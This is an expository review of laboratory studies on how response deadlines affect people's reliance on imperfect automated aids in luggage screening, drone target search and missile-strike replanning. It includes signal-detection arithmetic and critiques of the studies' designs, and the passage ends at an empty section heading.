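# Laboratory Experiments on Response Deadlines and Reliance on Automated Aids

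## How a deadline experiment with an imperfect aid is built and scored

In laboratory deadline experiments with automated aids, people detect or classify something with help from a fallible aid while the experimenter varies how much time they have. The aid recommends an answer on each trial, and the person makes the final decision. Psychologists and human-factors researchers have run such studies since 2008 because baggage screeners, pilots and doctors often use such aids in a hurry. They want to know whether less time makes people follow the aid more often, and whether people then also repeat its mistakes. The answer may well depend on the aid's reliability, the share of trials on which its recommendation is correct.

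In one trial of a luggage-screening experiment in Berlin, a red circle appears on the screen for half a second. Red means that the aid has classed the coming X-ray image as a bag containing a gun or a knife (green would have meant no threat). After a pause, the bag appears for a fifth of a second and then goes grey, and a countdown starts, lasting 5 seconds for some participants and 10 for others. The participant moves a small window over the image with the mouse, uncovering one patch at a time, and presses one key for "target present" or another for "target absent". If the countdown runs out first, the trial counts as "absent". In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave each person 240 trials, half with the aid and half without it (the manual condition).

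Nearly every detail of that trial is a design choice, and other laboratories chose differently.

### Scoring the answers

A bag either holds a target or doesn't, and the person answers "present" or "absent", so a trial can end in four ways. Answering "present" is a hit if there is a target and a false alarm if there isn't. Answering "absent" is a miss if there is a target and a correct rejection if there isn't. The hit rate H is the share of target trials that are hits, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of target-free trials that are false alarms.

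Neither rate measures skill by itself: someone who answers "present" to every bag has a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory deals with this by assuming that each image gives the person some amount of inner evidence for a target, more on average when a target is really there, and that the person answers "present" whenever the evidence passes a cutoff. Skill and cutoff then get separate numbers. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the usual formulas:

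sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the person can't tell targets from non-targets. A negative c means that the person leans towards answering "present", and a positive c means that they lean towards "absent".

The same formulas work for an aid. In each block of 60 bags in the Berlin experiment, 30 had a target. The aid missed one of those and raised eight false alarms on the other 30, so it was right on 51 of 60 bags, or 85%. Its H is 29/30 = 0.967 and its F is 8/30 = 0.267. The z values are 1.834 and −0.623, which gives d′ = 2.46 and c = −0.61. (Rieger and colleagues report 2.59 and −0.56, because they used a variant of d′ and a correction for extreme rates.) An aid that is also right 85% of the time but splits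 its errors evenly between misses and false alarms, with H = 0.85 and F = 0.15, has a d′ of 2.07 and a c of 0. Although the two aids are equally reliable, a person who copied the Berlin aid would make almost only false alarms, while a person who copied the other would make as many misses as false alarms.

Once there is a deadline, it matters that z is infinite for anyone with a hit rate of 1 or a false-alarm rate of 0. One common fix is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of trials of each kind. A more serious problem is that d′ is independent of the cutoff only if the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread on both kinds of trial. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that this assumption can't be tested with present-or-absent answers.

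The rule for late answers can also distort the criterion. Suppose a person runs out of time on a fifth of all trials, and on the rest has H = 0.90 and F = 0.10, which gives d′ = 2.56 and no bias toward either answer. If late answers count as "absent", H falls to 0.72 and F to 0.08, so d′ falls to 1.99 and the criterion rises to +0.41. The person then looks cautious, although they showed no bias on the trials they finished.

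### Compliance and reliance

Going along with an aid's alarms and going along with its silence may be different habits. Joachim Meyer, who studies warning systems, called them compliance and reliance. In a detection task, compliance means answering "present" when the aid does, and reliance (in this narrow sense) means answering "absent" when the aid raises no alarm. A hurried person repeats the aid's false alarms by complying and its misses by relying on it.

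Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, explain that false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. Designers usually set the alarm threshold low because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm, so aids in actual use tend to produce more false alarms than misses.

The data are less tidy than that. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, had 60 students look for the digit 3 in a blurred grid of nine digits, with a red or green cue two seconds before each grid. They measured each person's criterion in blocks without cues, then separately after red and after green cues, and defined

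compliance = c(no cues) − c(after red)

reliance = c(after green) − c(no cues)

Zero on either measure means that the cue did not change which way the person was leaning. Compliance hardly differed between groups whose green cues were right 75% and 95% of the time. But when only 75% of the red cues were right, reliance disappeared. People stopped using the green cues as well, even though 90% of those were correct. So false alarms can reduce people's trust in both kinds of cue, and a single measure of "following the aid" may average two quite different behaviours.

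The term "reliance" can also mislead, because researchers on AI advice mostly use it for following an aid's advice in any way. "Dependence" is the safer general term for the extent to which the aid's recommendation changes the person's answer.

### What the clock covers, and when the advice comes

A response deadline, like the one used in Berlin, covers the time spent looking, weighing the evidence and pressing the key. The aid's recommendation requires no searching, so a person who has found nothing with half a second left can still follow it. Participants gain little from stopping early except a shorter session.

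A viewing limit removes the material after a set time but sets no deadline for the answer. Wiczorek and colleagues showed each grid for two seconds and then had people click "threat" or "no threat". This limited how much people could see but left them time to weigh a half-seen digit against a red cue. If people rely on the aid more under a viewing limit, it is probably because they saw too little rather than because they had to think quickly.

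A time limit on a whole block of cases changes the incentives. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to prescribe medicines to as many sick aliens as they could. One experiment used 5-minute shifts and another used a single 20-minute block. A second timer recommended 60 seconds per alien, but people could go over, in which case it turned red and counted into negative numbers. Accepting the AI's answer for one alien left more time for the others, so people had a sensible reason to follow it even when they could have worked out the answer themselves.

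The experimenter must also decide whether advice comes before or after the person's own judgement. In an advice-first design, the recommendation comes before the person inspects the material, so it can steer the search, cut it short or replace it. In a judgement-first design, the person commits to an answer, sees the recommendation and may revise. By then the advice can't save any searching and can only change the person's mind. Swaroop and colleagues, who used both orders, note that in this design experts who have already put in the effort may pay less attention to what the aid adds. The experimenter must also choose which phase to time. Hurrying only the first answer leaves people with a poor judgement but plenty of time to think about the advice, while hurrying only the revision leaves them with a better judgement but little time to think about the advice.

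A big advantage of judgement-first is that it records what the person thought before the advice arrived. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of AI advice, of which 20 used this order and four showed the advice together with the task (some did both). The luggage trial above is advice-first, so it leaves no such record.

### Why agreement is not yet dependence

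The simplest measure is agreement, the share of trials on which the participant's final answer matches the aid's. It's easy to misread as reliance, because a participant and an aid that are both usually right will usually agree even if the participant ignores the aid.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. (It is an illustration, not a model that any of these studies used.) Let the aid be right with probability r and the person, working alone, with probability p. There are two possible answers, and the two parties' errors are independent. A person who ignores the aid completely still agrees with it whenever both are right or both are wrong:

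agreement = rp + (1 − r)(1 − p)

If the aid's accuracy is r = 0.95, a person with time to look, whose own accuracy is p = 0.90, agrees with it on 86% of trials. If haste reduces the person's accuracy to p = 0.70, agreement falls to 68%. Haste alone should therefore lower agreement with a good aid, by 2r − 1 = 0.9 points for every point of accuracy the person loses. With a poor aid, at r = 0.65, the same loss of accuracy lowers agreement only from 62% to 56%.

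Two groups can agree with the aid equally often but depend on it to different degrees. For example, a laboratory might find 86% agreement both with and without a deadline. If the group without a deadline ignored the aid, and the deadline group could answer only 70% of trials correctly alone, then the deadline group must have followed the aid blindly on about 56% of trials to reach 86% agreement.

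Overreliance, which means accepting the recommendation when it is wrong, has the opposite problem. With two possible answers, a person who ignores the aid will still match its wrong recommendation whenever they are wrong themselves. That happens on 10% of the aid's errors at p = 0.90 and on 30% at p = 0.70, so apparent overreliance triples even though nobody is relying on the aid. Swaroop and colleagues scored overreliance this way, as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people's answers matched. Their participants had several medicines to choose from, however, which makes two wrong answers less likely to coincide.

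Raees and Papangelis list all eight combinations of right and wrong for the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer. When all three are wrong, the traditional scoring counts the case as over-reliance, while a newer scheme leaves it out. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) goes further and defines reliance, in the broad sense, only for trials on which the person's own answer and the AI's differ. Reliance is then the probability that the person goes with the AI on those trials.

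Judgement-first studies can estimate that probability directly. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people's illusions about their own competence affect their use of AI advice, gives the usual formula, the switch fraction, which is the number of times a person switched to the aid's answer divided by the number of initial disagreements. An advice-first study has to estimate the probability indirectly, using a manual condition with the same time limit. Accuracy in the manual condition gives the agreement to expect from people who ignore the aid, and any agreement above that level indicates dependence.

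Even this method is approximate, because it assumes that people look just as carefully with an aid as without one and that their errors are independent of the aid's. Rieger and colleagues found that the aid led people to give up earlier on target-free bags. Independence is a reasonable assumption when the experimenter scripts the aid's mistakes without regard to how hard each image is, but a real classifier may well fail on the same murky images as people do, and the two then agree more often than the formula predicts. Some of the older literature doesn't try to separate dependence from agreement; Wickens and Colcombe describe dependence simply as agreement with the automation's advice. When a human-factors paper reports that dependence rose, it's worth checking what the researchers counted.

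### What blind following can buy

Suppose next that people do depend on the aid, in the crudest possible way. On a share w of trials they copy the recommendation without looking, and on the rest they judge for themselves. Then

accuracy = wr + (1 − w)p

| Aid reliability (r) | Person alone (p) | Share followed (w) | Agreement | Accuracy | Aid's errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 89% | 91% | 28% |
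| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 74% | 75% | 44% |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 95% | 91% | 89% |
| 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 70% | 85% | 28% |
| 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 65% | 69% | 44% |
| 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 87% | 66.5% | 79% |

With the good aid, an unhurried person who follows it on a fifth of trials gets 91% right. If a deadline cuts the person's own accuracy to 70%, they must follow the aid on 84% of trials to match that score, so a deadline that only doubles or triples how often they follow it still lowers their score. If a gentler deadline leaves their own accuracy at 85%, they must still follow the aid on more than 60% of trials to beat 91%. Time pressure therefore improves performance only if it makes people follow the aid much more often while reducing their own accuracy only moderately.

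With the poor aid, accuracy drops from 85% to 66.5% when haste lowers p to 0.70 and the rate of following, w, rises from 0.20 to 0.70. Most of this loss comes from the drop in p. If the hurried person had kept w at 0.20, accuracy would have been 69%, so the extra following accounts for only 2.5 of the 18.5 points lost. But the extra following raises the share of the aid's errors that the person accepts from 44% to 79%. Final accuracy is thus a weak guide to overreliance when the hurried person is hardly more accurate than the aid.

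Blindly following an aid breaks even when the aid's reliability (r) equals the person's accuracy without it (p). A deadline can make an aid worth following by lowering p. Following an aid that is right 75% of the time hurts a person who gets 90% alone, but helps the same person once haste has lowered their accuracy to 70%. Wickens and Colcombe cite evidence that people may keep depending on an aid whose reliability has dropped below about 0.75, even when they would do better to ignore it.

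These results point in the same direction as an early report. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people search for targets in a simulated drone task. They found that time pressure made participants more likely to depend on the aid, which helped them when the aid was highly reliable and hurt them when it wasn't.

### Beating the aid

Under blind following, accuracy is a weighted average of r and p. So when the aid is more accurate than the person, the pair can't do better than the aid alone, and they match it only if the person follows it every time.

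To do better than the aid, a person has to contradict it at the right moments. With two possible answers, contradicting a wrong recommendation gains a correct answer and contradicting a right one loses one. An aid with r = 0.95 gives 19 right recommendations for every wrong one, so the person must contradict wrong recommendations at more than 19 times the rate of right ones to come out ahead. Someone at p = 0.90 who ignores the aid has a ratio of 9 to 1, and someone at p = 0.70 a ratio of 7 to 3. Blindly following the aid on some trials doesn't improve the ratio, because it reduces both rates by the same proportion. Guo and colleagues draw a related distinction in their scoring between the loss from following the AI too much or too little and the loss from following it on the wrong occasions.

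Selective following means following the aid when one's own evidence is weak and overruling it when the evidence is strong. *Calculating Optimal d′ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a recent experiment on diagnostic aids, uses signal detection theory to derive the ideal criterion for doing this. If P is the probability of a target given the aid's recommendation, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best criterion is ln[(1 − P)/P] / d′. Suppose targets appear on half the trials and the aid is right 95% of the time, whether or not a target is present. A person who gets 90% correct alone should then shift the criterion to −1.15 after a red cue and +1.15 after a green one. Doing this perfectly gives 97.0% correct, two points better than the aid. For a person who gets 70% alone, the ideal criteria are −2.81 and +2.81, which means almost never contradicting the aid. This gives 95.0%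 correct, only about two hundredths of a percentage point better than always following the aid. So if haste lowers unaided accuracy this much, it removes most of the opportunity for selective following, at least with an aid this good.

People fall short of the ideal even without a deadline. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people who had a 93% reliable aid with seven statistical models of how a person and an aid might combine their judgements, and found that they performed below the best possible level. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), the experiment behind the supplement, 127 people also made consistently suboptimal use of their aid. Wiczorek and colleagues' better cues had a d′ of 3.03, but people who had both the cues and the images reached only 2.05 in the first aided block and 2.39 in the second, so they would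 have done better by always following the cue.

That shortfall gives a deadline its only chance of helping, since people who underuse a good aid can do better if they are pushed to rely on it more. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 experiment by Stephen Rice and David Keller in which hurried people with a highly reliable aid equalled or exceeded the aid's own performance. People can equal the aid just by following it on nearly every trial. To exceed it by more than chance would produce, they would have to become good at spotting its mistakes despite having less time to look.

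## The first target-detection experiments, 2008 to 2013

Rice and Keller's hurried participants did better with their aid than participants who had time to spare, which is surprising because haste usually makes people worse at finding things. Stephen Rice, then a human-factors researcher at New Mexico State University, attributed the difference to people's tendency, when they aren't rushed, to mistakenly overrule aids that are more accurate than they are. If a deadline stops them from doing that, the gain may outweigh what they lose by searching less.

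### Why people overrule a better aid

By 2007, when Wickens and Colcombe summed up the work on alarms and target cues, researchers already knew that people with an aid more reliable than themselves do better than they would alone, but worse than they would by always following the aid. Raja Parasuraman had reported this in 1987. People become even warier when the aid makes mistakes. False alarms reduce compliance, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect, and misses reduce reliance. Experiments on cued target search by Maltz and Shinar (2003) and on drone control by Dixon and Wickens (2006) supported this pattern. In 2007, Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley asked whether the two effects are independent and whether false alarms do more damage than misses.

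Some of these experiments put participants under time pressure by giving them a second task rather than a deadline. In Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit simulation, student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while a new aircraft appeared on a traffic display every 10 seconds. A collision alert was right about 75% of the time. Its basic version made 10 false alarms and 10 misses per 80 aircraft in one experiment, and 16 false alarms and 4 misses in the other. With more false alarms, the pilots complied less but tracked the cursor better and judged conflicts more accurately. Part of the reason may be that pilots could wait before deciding, and later answers were often better because it's easier to see whether two aircraft will collide once they are close. A response deadline removes the option to wait, so findings about people doing two tasks don't necessarily apply to people working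 to a deadline.

A more exact account of the underuse, which goes back to work by Robinson and Sorkin in 1985, is that people use a "sluggish" cutoff, moving their response criterion in the direction the aid recommends but by less than they should. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) tested this account.

Shifting too little lowers accuracy more for weak searchers than for strong ones. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time. For a person who gets 90% right alone, the ideal shift is 1.15 in either direction. Shifting half that far gives 95.8% correct, which still beats the aid, but a quarter of the ideal shift gives 93.7%, which is worse than copying the aid. For a person who gets only 70% right alone, the ideal shift is 2.81. Half of that gives 93.4%, and a quarter gives 86.7%, more than eight points below the best they could do.

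The experiment in *Leaving money on the table* supports this. Its participants fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. A deadline makes any search harder, so on this evidence hurried people with a good aid have the most to gain from trusting it more. They may not do so, because people who are having difficulty could just as well go on adjusting too little to the aid's advice.

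### Haste as a remedy

Rice first reported greater dependence on automation and better performance under time pressure in September 2008, at the annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society in New York. He wrote the four-page paper, *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), with Hughes, Keller and McCarley. McCarley, who had already studied false alarms and misses, kept working on the underuse of aids and also co-wrote *Leaving money on the table*.

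Rice and Keller's fuller report followed in 2009 in the journal *Cognitive Technology*. Their participants had a highly reliable aid. As *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes the results, people with enough time tended to ignore the aid's recommendation and so scored below the aid itself, while people under time pressure tended to comply. (In these papers "comply" has its everyday meaning of doing what the aid recommends, which covers both compliance and reliance in the narrow senses.)

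An experiment that uses only a highly reliable aid can't show what happens when following the aid is a bad idea. Rice and colleagues therefore varied both reliability and time pressure in the drone experiment they presented at an aviation psychology symposium in 2009. Time pressure helped people with a reliable aid and hurt people with a poor one.

Time pressure affects performance in two ways. It makes people rely more on the aid, which helps or hurts depending on how good the aid is, and it makes their own search worse. The worse search accounted for most of the loss with a poor aid in the earlier worked example. Only a manual condition with the same deadline can separate the two effects.

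Time pressure can improve choices even when people have no aid. In *Time-pressure effects on performance in a base-rate task* (2004), people learned from experience how likely each outcome was after each of two cues, and then predicted the outcome. In one of the comparisons, people under time pressure predicted the more likely outcome more often, and their performance improved. People in such tasks often predict each outcome about as often as it occurs. If one of two outcomes follows a cue 80% of the time, someone who predicts it on 80% of trials is right on only 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while someone who predicts it every time is right on 80%. An aid's recommendation is also a cue of this kind, so a person who occasionally overrules a good aid for no particular reason makes the same mistake.

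*Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) cites Rice and Keller's result as an example of how pressure can harm decisions about when to rely on automation. The paper argues that demanding conditions use up mental resources, so people decide by intuition instead of deliberation. Their scores can still rise, because a person who follows a 95% reliable aid on impulse will do very well, but that success reflects the aid's accuracy rather than the person's judgment.

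### What a half-finished search is worth

A person can overrule an aid that has stayed silent as soon as they find the target, which can happen at any moment. Overruling an alarm takes a nearly complete search, because they have to be fairly sure that no target is there. This difference may explain a good part of these results.

A simple model (an illustration, like the earlier arithmetic on blind following) shows how far this goes. Suppose that half the images contain a target and that the aid is right with probability r on both kinds of image. The person gets through a share s of the image before the time runs out. They recognise the target if they reach it, and never mistake anything else for one. If the aid has raised an alarm and the person has found nothing, the probability that there is a target is

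P(target) = r(1 − s) / [r(1 − s) + (1 − r)]

With r = 0.95, an alarm is still 90% likely to be correct after a person has searched half the image without finding a target. This probability drops below 50% only after they have searched 94.7% of the image. With r = 0.65, it drops below 50% after 46%. So a careful person with a very good aid should accept nearly every alarm unless they have time to finish the search, but with a poor aid they can reasonably reject an alarm about halfway through.

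The table compares three ways of answering. A person who ignores the aid answers "present" only when they find a target. A person who combines their own search with the aid answers "present" if they find a target or if the aid raises an alarm. A person who copies the aid doesn't search.

| Aid reliability | Share of image searched | Ignoring the aid | Combining | Copying the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
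| 95% | 90% | 95.0% | 97.3% | 95% |
| 95% | 50% | 75.0% | 96.3% | 95% |
| 95% | 25% | 62.5% | 95.6% | 95% |
| 65% | 90% | 95.0% | 80.8% | 65% |
| 65% | 50% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 65% |
| 65% | 25% | 62.5% | 69.4% | 65% |

The rows for the good aid suggest how hurried people could exceed its accuracy without any special talent for judging when it is wrong. They accept every alarm and otherwise search as much of the image as they can. Searching half of an image corrects half of the aid's misses and none of its false alarms. If Rice and Keller's participants did this, their improvement over the aid should come entirely from images on which the aid missed a target. Neither a total score nor a single measure of dependence can show whether it did.

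The rows for the poor aid are relevant to the drone experiment. When the searched share falls from 90% to 25%, the best available score falls from 95% to 69.4%. Performance suffers badly under time pressure, as Rice and colleagues found, but following the alarms is now the better policy by about seven points. A poor aid becomes worth using once the person has hardly any time to look. A hurried person who also stops searching, and reports no target whenever the aid gives no alarm, loses about four of those seven points.

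So the results with the unreliable aid don't by themselves prove that the added dependence was a mistake. It may have been a mistake under a mild deadline but sensible under a severe one. The model also overstates the searcher's accuracy, since people looking at aerial images do overlook targets in plain view and mistake other objects for them. Both kinds of error weaken the person's own evidence and strengthen the case for following the aid.

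### Keeping the habit without the deadline

In *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2010) tested whether people who had followed an aid under a deadline would keep following it once the deadline was removed. People should go back to overruling the aid if they had followed it only for lack of time, but continue if they had learned that following it gave good results. The "time pressure heuristic" is the rule of thumb that hurried people fall back on, which is to do what the aid recommends. The 72 participants, students at New Mexico State University, again did a simulated target search, with an aid that was 95% reliable.

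Each student took part in two sessions, with time pressure in both, in neither, only in the first, or only in the second. The most informative group is the one that had time pressure only in the first. If those students do as well in the second session as students who are still under pressure, they no longer need the deadline to perform that well. If they do better than students who had plenty of time in both sessions, the difference must come from the first session.

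Students who had started under time pressure performed equally well in the second session whether or not the time pressure continued. Rice and colleagues also report that the students kept complying with the aid when they had more time to overrule it, and conclude that the students had found compliance beneficial. Equal scores alone wouldn't establish that they kept complying, because one group could have been copying the aid while the other used the extra time to search well.

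Mental overload alone does not easily explain this, since these students were no longer overloaded. Learning fits better, but so does the possibility that people stick with an aid during a long task because following it is less work than searching. With a 95% reliable aid, a student who had learned that the aid was reliable would behave the same way as one who had stopped making the effort to search. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to make the aid less reliable in the second session and see who noticed, and none of the four sequences did this.

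The claim of equal performance also rests on small groups. If the 72 students were divided evenly, each sequence had 18. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is nearly a full standard deviation. If the students' scores had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, a real gap of 2 or 3 points could easily have gone unnoticed. With an aid at 95%, that gap is a large part of what anyone could gain or lose by following it a little more or less strictly. The finding that students kept complying is more secure than the finding that the deadline made no difference.

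### Bad strategy or inconsistent answering

Rice and the psychologist David Trafimow also had a more general theory of why people score below their best, potential performance theory (PPT), which they published in 2008. It distinguishes two reasons a person can do badly. They may have a poor strategy, such as looking in the wrong places or trusting the wrong cue, or they may apply a good strategy inconsistently.

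To separate the two, the experimenter has each person go through the same trials twice. The correlation between the two sets of answers measures consistency. The correlation between the answers and the truth measures performance. Random inconsistency weakens the second correlation in a predictable way, and a formula that psychologists have long used to correct for unreliable tests undoes the weakening:

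potential correlation = observed correlation / √consistency

If targets appear on half the trials and the person answers "present" half the time, accuracy equals the correlation plus 1, divided by 2. A person with 70% correct therefore has an observed correlation of 0.40. If their consistency is 0.25, their potential correlation is 0.40 / √0.25 = 0.80, so they would get 90% right if they applied their own strategy without wavering. If their consistency is 0.64, their potential correlation is only 0.50 and their potential accuracy 75%, and they would need a better strategy to exceed that.

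*Using PPT to analyze suboptimal human-automation performance* (2010) brought the theory to bear on the underuse of aids. What the theory can contribute is easiest to see with a few made-up people who all base their answers on a 95% reliable aid and see the same recommendations on both passes:

| How the person uses the aid | Accuracy | Consistency | Potential accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrules it on a random 20% of trials | 77% | 0.36 | 95% |
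| Overrules it on the same arbitrary 20% of images each time | 77% | 1.00 | 77% |
| Overrules it on a random 5% of trials | 90.5% | 0.81 | 95% |
| Always follows it | 95% | 1.00 | 95% |

PPT can distinguish the people in the top two rows, which the usual measures can't do because both people have the same score and the same rate of agreement with the aid. The person who overrules the aid at random has the right strategy on average, and would gain 18 points by sticking to it. The other person overrules the aid on the same images each time because of a mistaken idea about which images it gets wrong, so sticking to that idea won't help.

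Rice and Trafimow applied this in *Time pressure heuristics can improve performance due to increased consistency* (2012). As the title indicates, they argue that hurried people can do better because they apply a simple rule consistently. In the table, a deadline moves people from the top row to the bottom one without giving them a better strategy or making them better at searching.

People normally become less consistent as a task gets harder. *The harder the task the more inconsistent the performance* reports three visual search experiments that made the search harder by adding items, reducing contrast or adding distracters in the background. In each, people's scores dropped mainly because they became less consistent. *Using potential performance theory to analyze systematic and random factors* found much the same when people had to count between four and nine dots after a brief look. With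 more dots, consistency fell, while potential performance stayed about the same until the largest displays. A deadline on an unaided search should therefore make answers less consistent. If hurried people with an aid become more consistent, they have probably moved away from their own search and towards the recommendation, because the recommendation is the only part of the task that hurrying doesn't make less clear. Rice, Trafimow and colleagues (2010), in *Using PPT to correct for inconsistency in a speeded task*, also applied the theory to speeded answers.

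Following the aid more consistently can explain why the deadline in the drone experiment improved performance with a good aid, but it can't by itself explain why Rice and colleagues found worse performance with an unreliable one. Suppose an aid is 65% reliable. A person who overrules it at random on a fifth of trials gets 59% right, and if a deadline makes them follow it every time, they get 65%. The deadline should therefore help even with a poor aid, as long as the earlier overruling was random. Since performance got worse instead, the unhurried participants must have been doing something useful with their time, such as finding targets the aid had missed, and the deadline must have interfered with it.

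PPT also assumes that a person uses the same strategy on both passes, which the retention study gives some reason to doubt. Suppose someone relies on their own eyes on the first pass, getting 80% right, but has learned to copy a 95% reliable aid by the second. If their errors are independent of the aid's, the correlation between the two passes is only 0.54. Their average accuracy is 87.5%, which gives an observed correlation of 0.75, and the formula then yields a potential accuracy of 101%, because it treats a single, sensible change of strategy as noise. An experiment on whether people learn to follow an aid would have to check for such a change before attributing an improvement to consistency.

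### Easy and hard targets

By 2013 Rice himself was limiting the claim. In *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Casey Tunstall and Rice varied both the time pressure and how hard the target was to find. Time pressure helped less with easy targets than with hard ones. They conclude that it helps only when the target is hard to find, which doesn't quite follow, because a smaller benefit could still be a benefit. A practitioner would want to know whether time pressure helps at all with easy targets.

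One reason to expect such a difference is that people who can find the target easily have little need of an aid, so they gain less from being made to follow it. Suppose that people with enough time follow a 95% reliable aid on a fifth of trials, that hurried people follow it on four fifths, and that hurrying lowers everyone's unaided accuracy by 10 percentage points. If the targets are hard and an unhurried person alone gets 70% right, hurrying raises the score with the aid from 75% to 88%. If the targets are easy and an unhurried person alone gets 95% right, hurrying lowers the score with the aid from 95% to 93%.

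The search model also leads to this conclusion. A person should have searched about 95% of the image before rejecting an alarm from a 95% reliable aid. When a target stands out from its background, people may be able to search that much even with a deadline, and they are then right to overrule the aid. But when they have to inspect the image patch by patch, the same deadline stops them long before they reach 95%.

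This also means that the same deadline doesn't put equal time pressure on both kinds of search. A deadline that cuts a hard search in half may barely shorten an easy one, which could explain why the benefit was smaller for easy targets. Experimenters could test this by setting each deadline at the same fraction of the time people normally take for that kind of target. A ceiling effect is another possible explanation, because people who already find nearly every easy target have little room to improve.

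Still, the result fits well with the later finding in *Leaving money on the table* that people lose the most of a good aid's potential benefit when the task is hard. One experiment looked for a benefit from time pressure and the other measured how far people fell short without it, and both found room for improvement in hard tasks. A year later, Tunstall, Rice and colleagues (2014) returned to the subject in *Time pressure has limited benefits for human-automation performance*, whose title is almost the same as the earlier paper's.

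### How far the remedy reaches

Rice and colleagues suggested that time pressure might be a way to eradicate under-dependence on highly reliable systems. The retention study makes this suggestion more attractive because it raises the possibility of using a deadline only in training.

The evidence for such a step is narrow. The students in the retention study were searching simulated scenes, and missing a target had no real consequences. An experienced image analyst would find more targets unaided than a student does, and a deadline is less useful the better people are at the task. If an analyst gets 95% right with enough time, blindly following a 95% reliable aid gains nothing, and a deadline can only take away the chance to combine the aid's judgement with a full search. The deadline also has to be short enough to discourage people from overruling good recommendations, but when the aid's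 quality is uncertain, a shorter deadline gives them less chance to discover that it is wrong.

Rice was also an author of all these experiments, and the reports from 2008, 2013 and the 2009 aviation symposium are conference papers of four to six pages. Neither is a reason to doubt the results, but an effect that one group finds repeatedly in similar tasks may depend on something those tasks share. When Rieger and Manzey (2020) studied the question in luggage screening, they wrote only that earlier research had suggested that time pressure might make people rely more on an aid. Later studies from other laboratories often didn't find the benefit.

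The proposal also works only if somebody already knows that the aid is highly reliable and will stay that way, and better evidence for the effect wouldn't solve that problem. That person could tell people how good the aid is, or let it decide alone, which would give the same 95% accuracy as a person who always follows it. A person is usually kept in the task to catch the other 5%. If the aid's accuracy later drops to 65% because the terrain or the targets have changed, a person who has learned to follow it every time will drop to 65% too, even with enough time to look for themselves.

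## Time limits in strike planning and uninhabited-vehicle tasks, 2009 to 2024

The aids in Rice's experiments classified one image at a time, and a person could check the answer by looking at the image. An aid that proposes a plan is harder to check, because the person has to redo at least part of the planning. People in a hurry might therefore accept more of its proposals and catch fewer of its mistakes. Researchers have studied this with simulated missile strikes and with uninhabited vehicles (drones and their counterparts on land and water).

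### Replanning a missile strike

In 2009 an MIT group that included M. L. Cummings predicted that people short of time would use automation more to cope. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* by having people assign Tomahawk missiles to missions. Each missile needed the right navigation equipment and warhead for its mission. A good plan also put high-priority missions first, used missiles likely to hit, and drew on ships due back in port soon. Participants could match missiles and missions by hand or call a function that produced a plan. The computed plan always met the equipment and warhead requirements but usually wasn't the best possible, and the participants knew this.

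The analysis covers 16 people, most of them MIT students, who each did a low-pressure and a high-pressure scenario. The low-pressure scenario had a five-minute limit. The high-pressure scenario began with the same limit, but after three and a half minutes new orders reversed the priorities of the missions, which left 90 seconds to replan.

The hypothesis held, at least for the number of calls to the automation. The odds of making more calls were twice as high in the high-pressure scenario (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). If 40% of people called the automation at least once when they had time, for example, doubled odds would mean that 57% did so under pressure, or about three more people out of 16. Boussemart and colleagues found no significant difference in calls during the first three and a half minutes, so the increase seems to have come later.

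After that, time became short and the plan people had been working on became obsolete. Someone with an hour to spare might also call for a new plan once the old one was useless. Separating the effect of time pressure from that of the obsolete plan would take a third scenario, in which the orders change but plenty of time remains.

Participants could also call the automation without accepting its whole plan. The best performer under high pressure called it after the new orders came in, then changed the assignment of two missiles. The computed plans were always workable and differed only in quality, so nobody could accept a wrong one, and the experiment therefore provides no evidence about overreliance.

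Overall scores hardly differed between the scenarios. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that the time pressure was too mild to affect scores, or that the extra automation offset the effect of haste. With 16 participants, a real difference could also have gone undetected.

In interviews afterwards, several participants said that they should have called the automation after the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think straight. Others avoided it because they expected to do better by hand. Unlike a luggage screener, who sees the red circle whether they want it or not, a strike planner has to remember that the tool exists and decide to use it, and haste can interfere with that decision too.

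### Five or ten seconds per image

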